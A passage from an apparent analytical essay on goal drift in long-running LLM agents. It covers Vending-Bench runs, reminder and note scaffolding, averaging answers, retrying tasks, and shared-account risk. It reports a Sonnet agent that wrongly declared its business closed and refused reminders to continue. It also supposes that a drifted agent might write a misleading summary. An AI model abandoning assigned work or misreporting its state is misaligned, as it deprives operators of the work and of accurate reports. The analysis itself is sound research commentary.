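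On either reading, the agents kept pursuing the same thing for several days. Hägele and colleagues' results would lead us to expect failures to be more scattered than this. But one incident can't refute a statistical trend, especially since people are far more likely to notice and investigate a coordinated attack than a thousand agents failing separately.

### Reminders and scaffolding

Developers can try to keep an agent focused with reminders and scaffolding, the software around a model that manages its tools, notes and instructions. The experiments on goal drift give this idea some support, since a more explicit prompt often reduced drift. Vending-Bench reminded agents to continue the mission whenever they stopped using their tools, but this rarely helped. After declaring its business closed, Sonnet answered several reminders with increasingly strange refusals and ended the run with an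 empty message.

The reminder to continue probably failed because it did not correct Sonnet's belief that the business no longer existed. Sonnet had not forgotten its mission. Asking it to check its storeroom might have worked better. Scaffolding that compares an agent's beliefs with the state of the world may therefore help more than scaffolding that only repeats the goal.

Notes help only if the agent uses them, and Sonnet never reread the long summaries it wrote of each day's business. A complete record can also do harm, as it did when models took over from GPT-4o mini. If pattern-matching causes much of the drift, it might be better to give a fresh agent only the goal, the current accounts and a short list of unfinished jobs. That summary would have to be accurate, though, and an agent that had drifted might write a misleading one.

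The scaffolding could also combine answers from several agents attempting the same task. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging the answers divided the variance by the number of answers. Bias stayed the same, because averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the agents make. They also point out that averaging is often impractical for actions in the world, which can be impossible to undo.

### Is imperfect focus enough?

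An agent doesn't need perfect focus to have large effects. In the first Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score was more than two and a half times the human's, even though it sold nothing in one of its five runs. A good run could gain thousands of dollars, while a failed one could not lose much more than the $500 starting balance. If these few runs were typical, someone with a hundred vending machines would have made more by assigning them to Sonnet than to a hundred people like the one tested, even though some of the agents would have failed.

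Retrying failed tasks can also make up for poor reliability, but only on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds, and only if someone can recognise a success. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore help it less than it would help an agent with an independent 50% chance on every attempt, which would have a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

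A paperclip maximiser made of many unreliable agents could therefore be very productive as long as each failure stayed small and separate. It would be in much more danger if one agent's failure could ruin the whole business. If a hundred agents shared a bank account and each independently had a 1% chance per year of emptying it, the chance that at least one would do so within a year would be about 63%.
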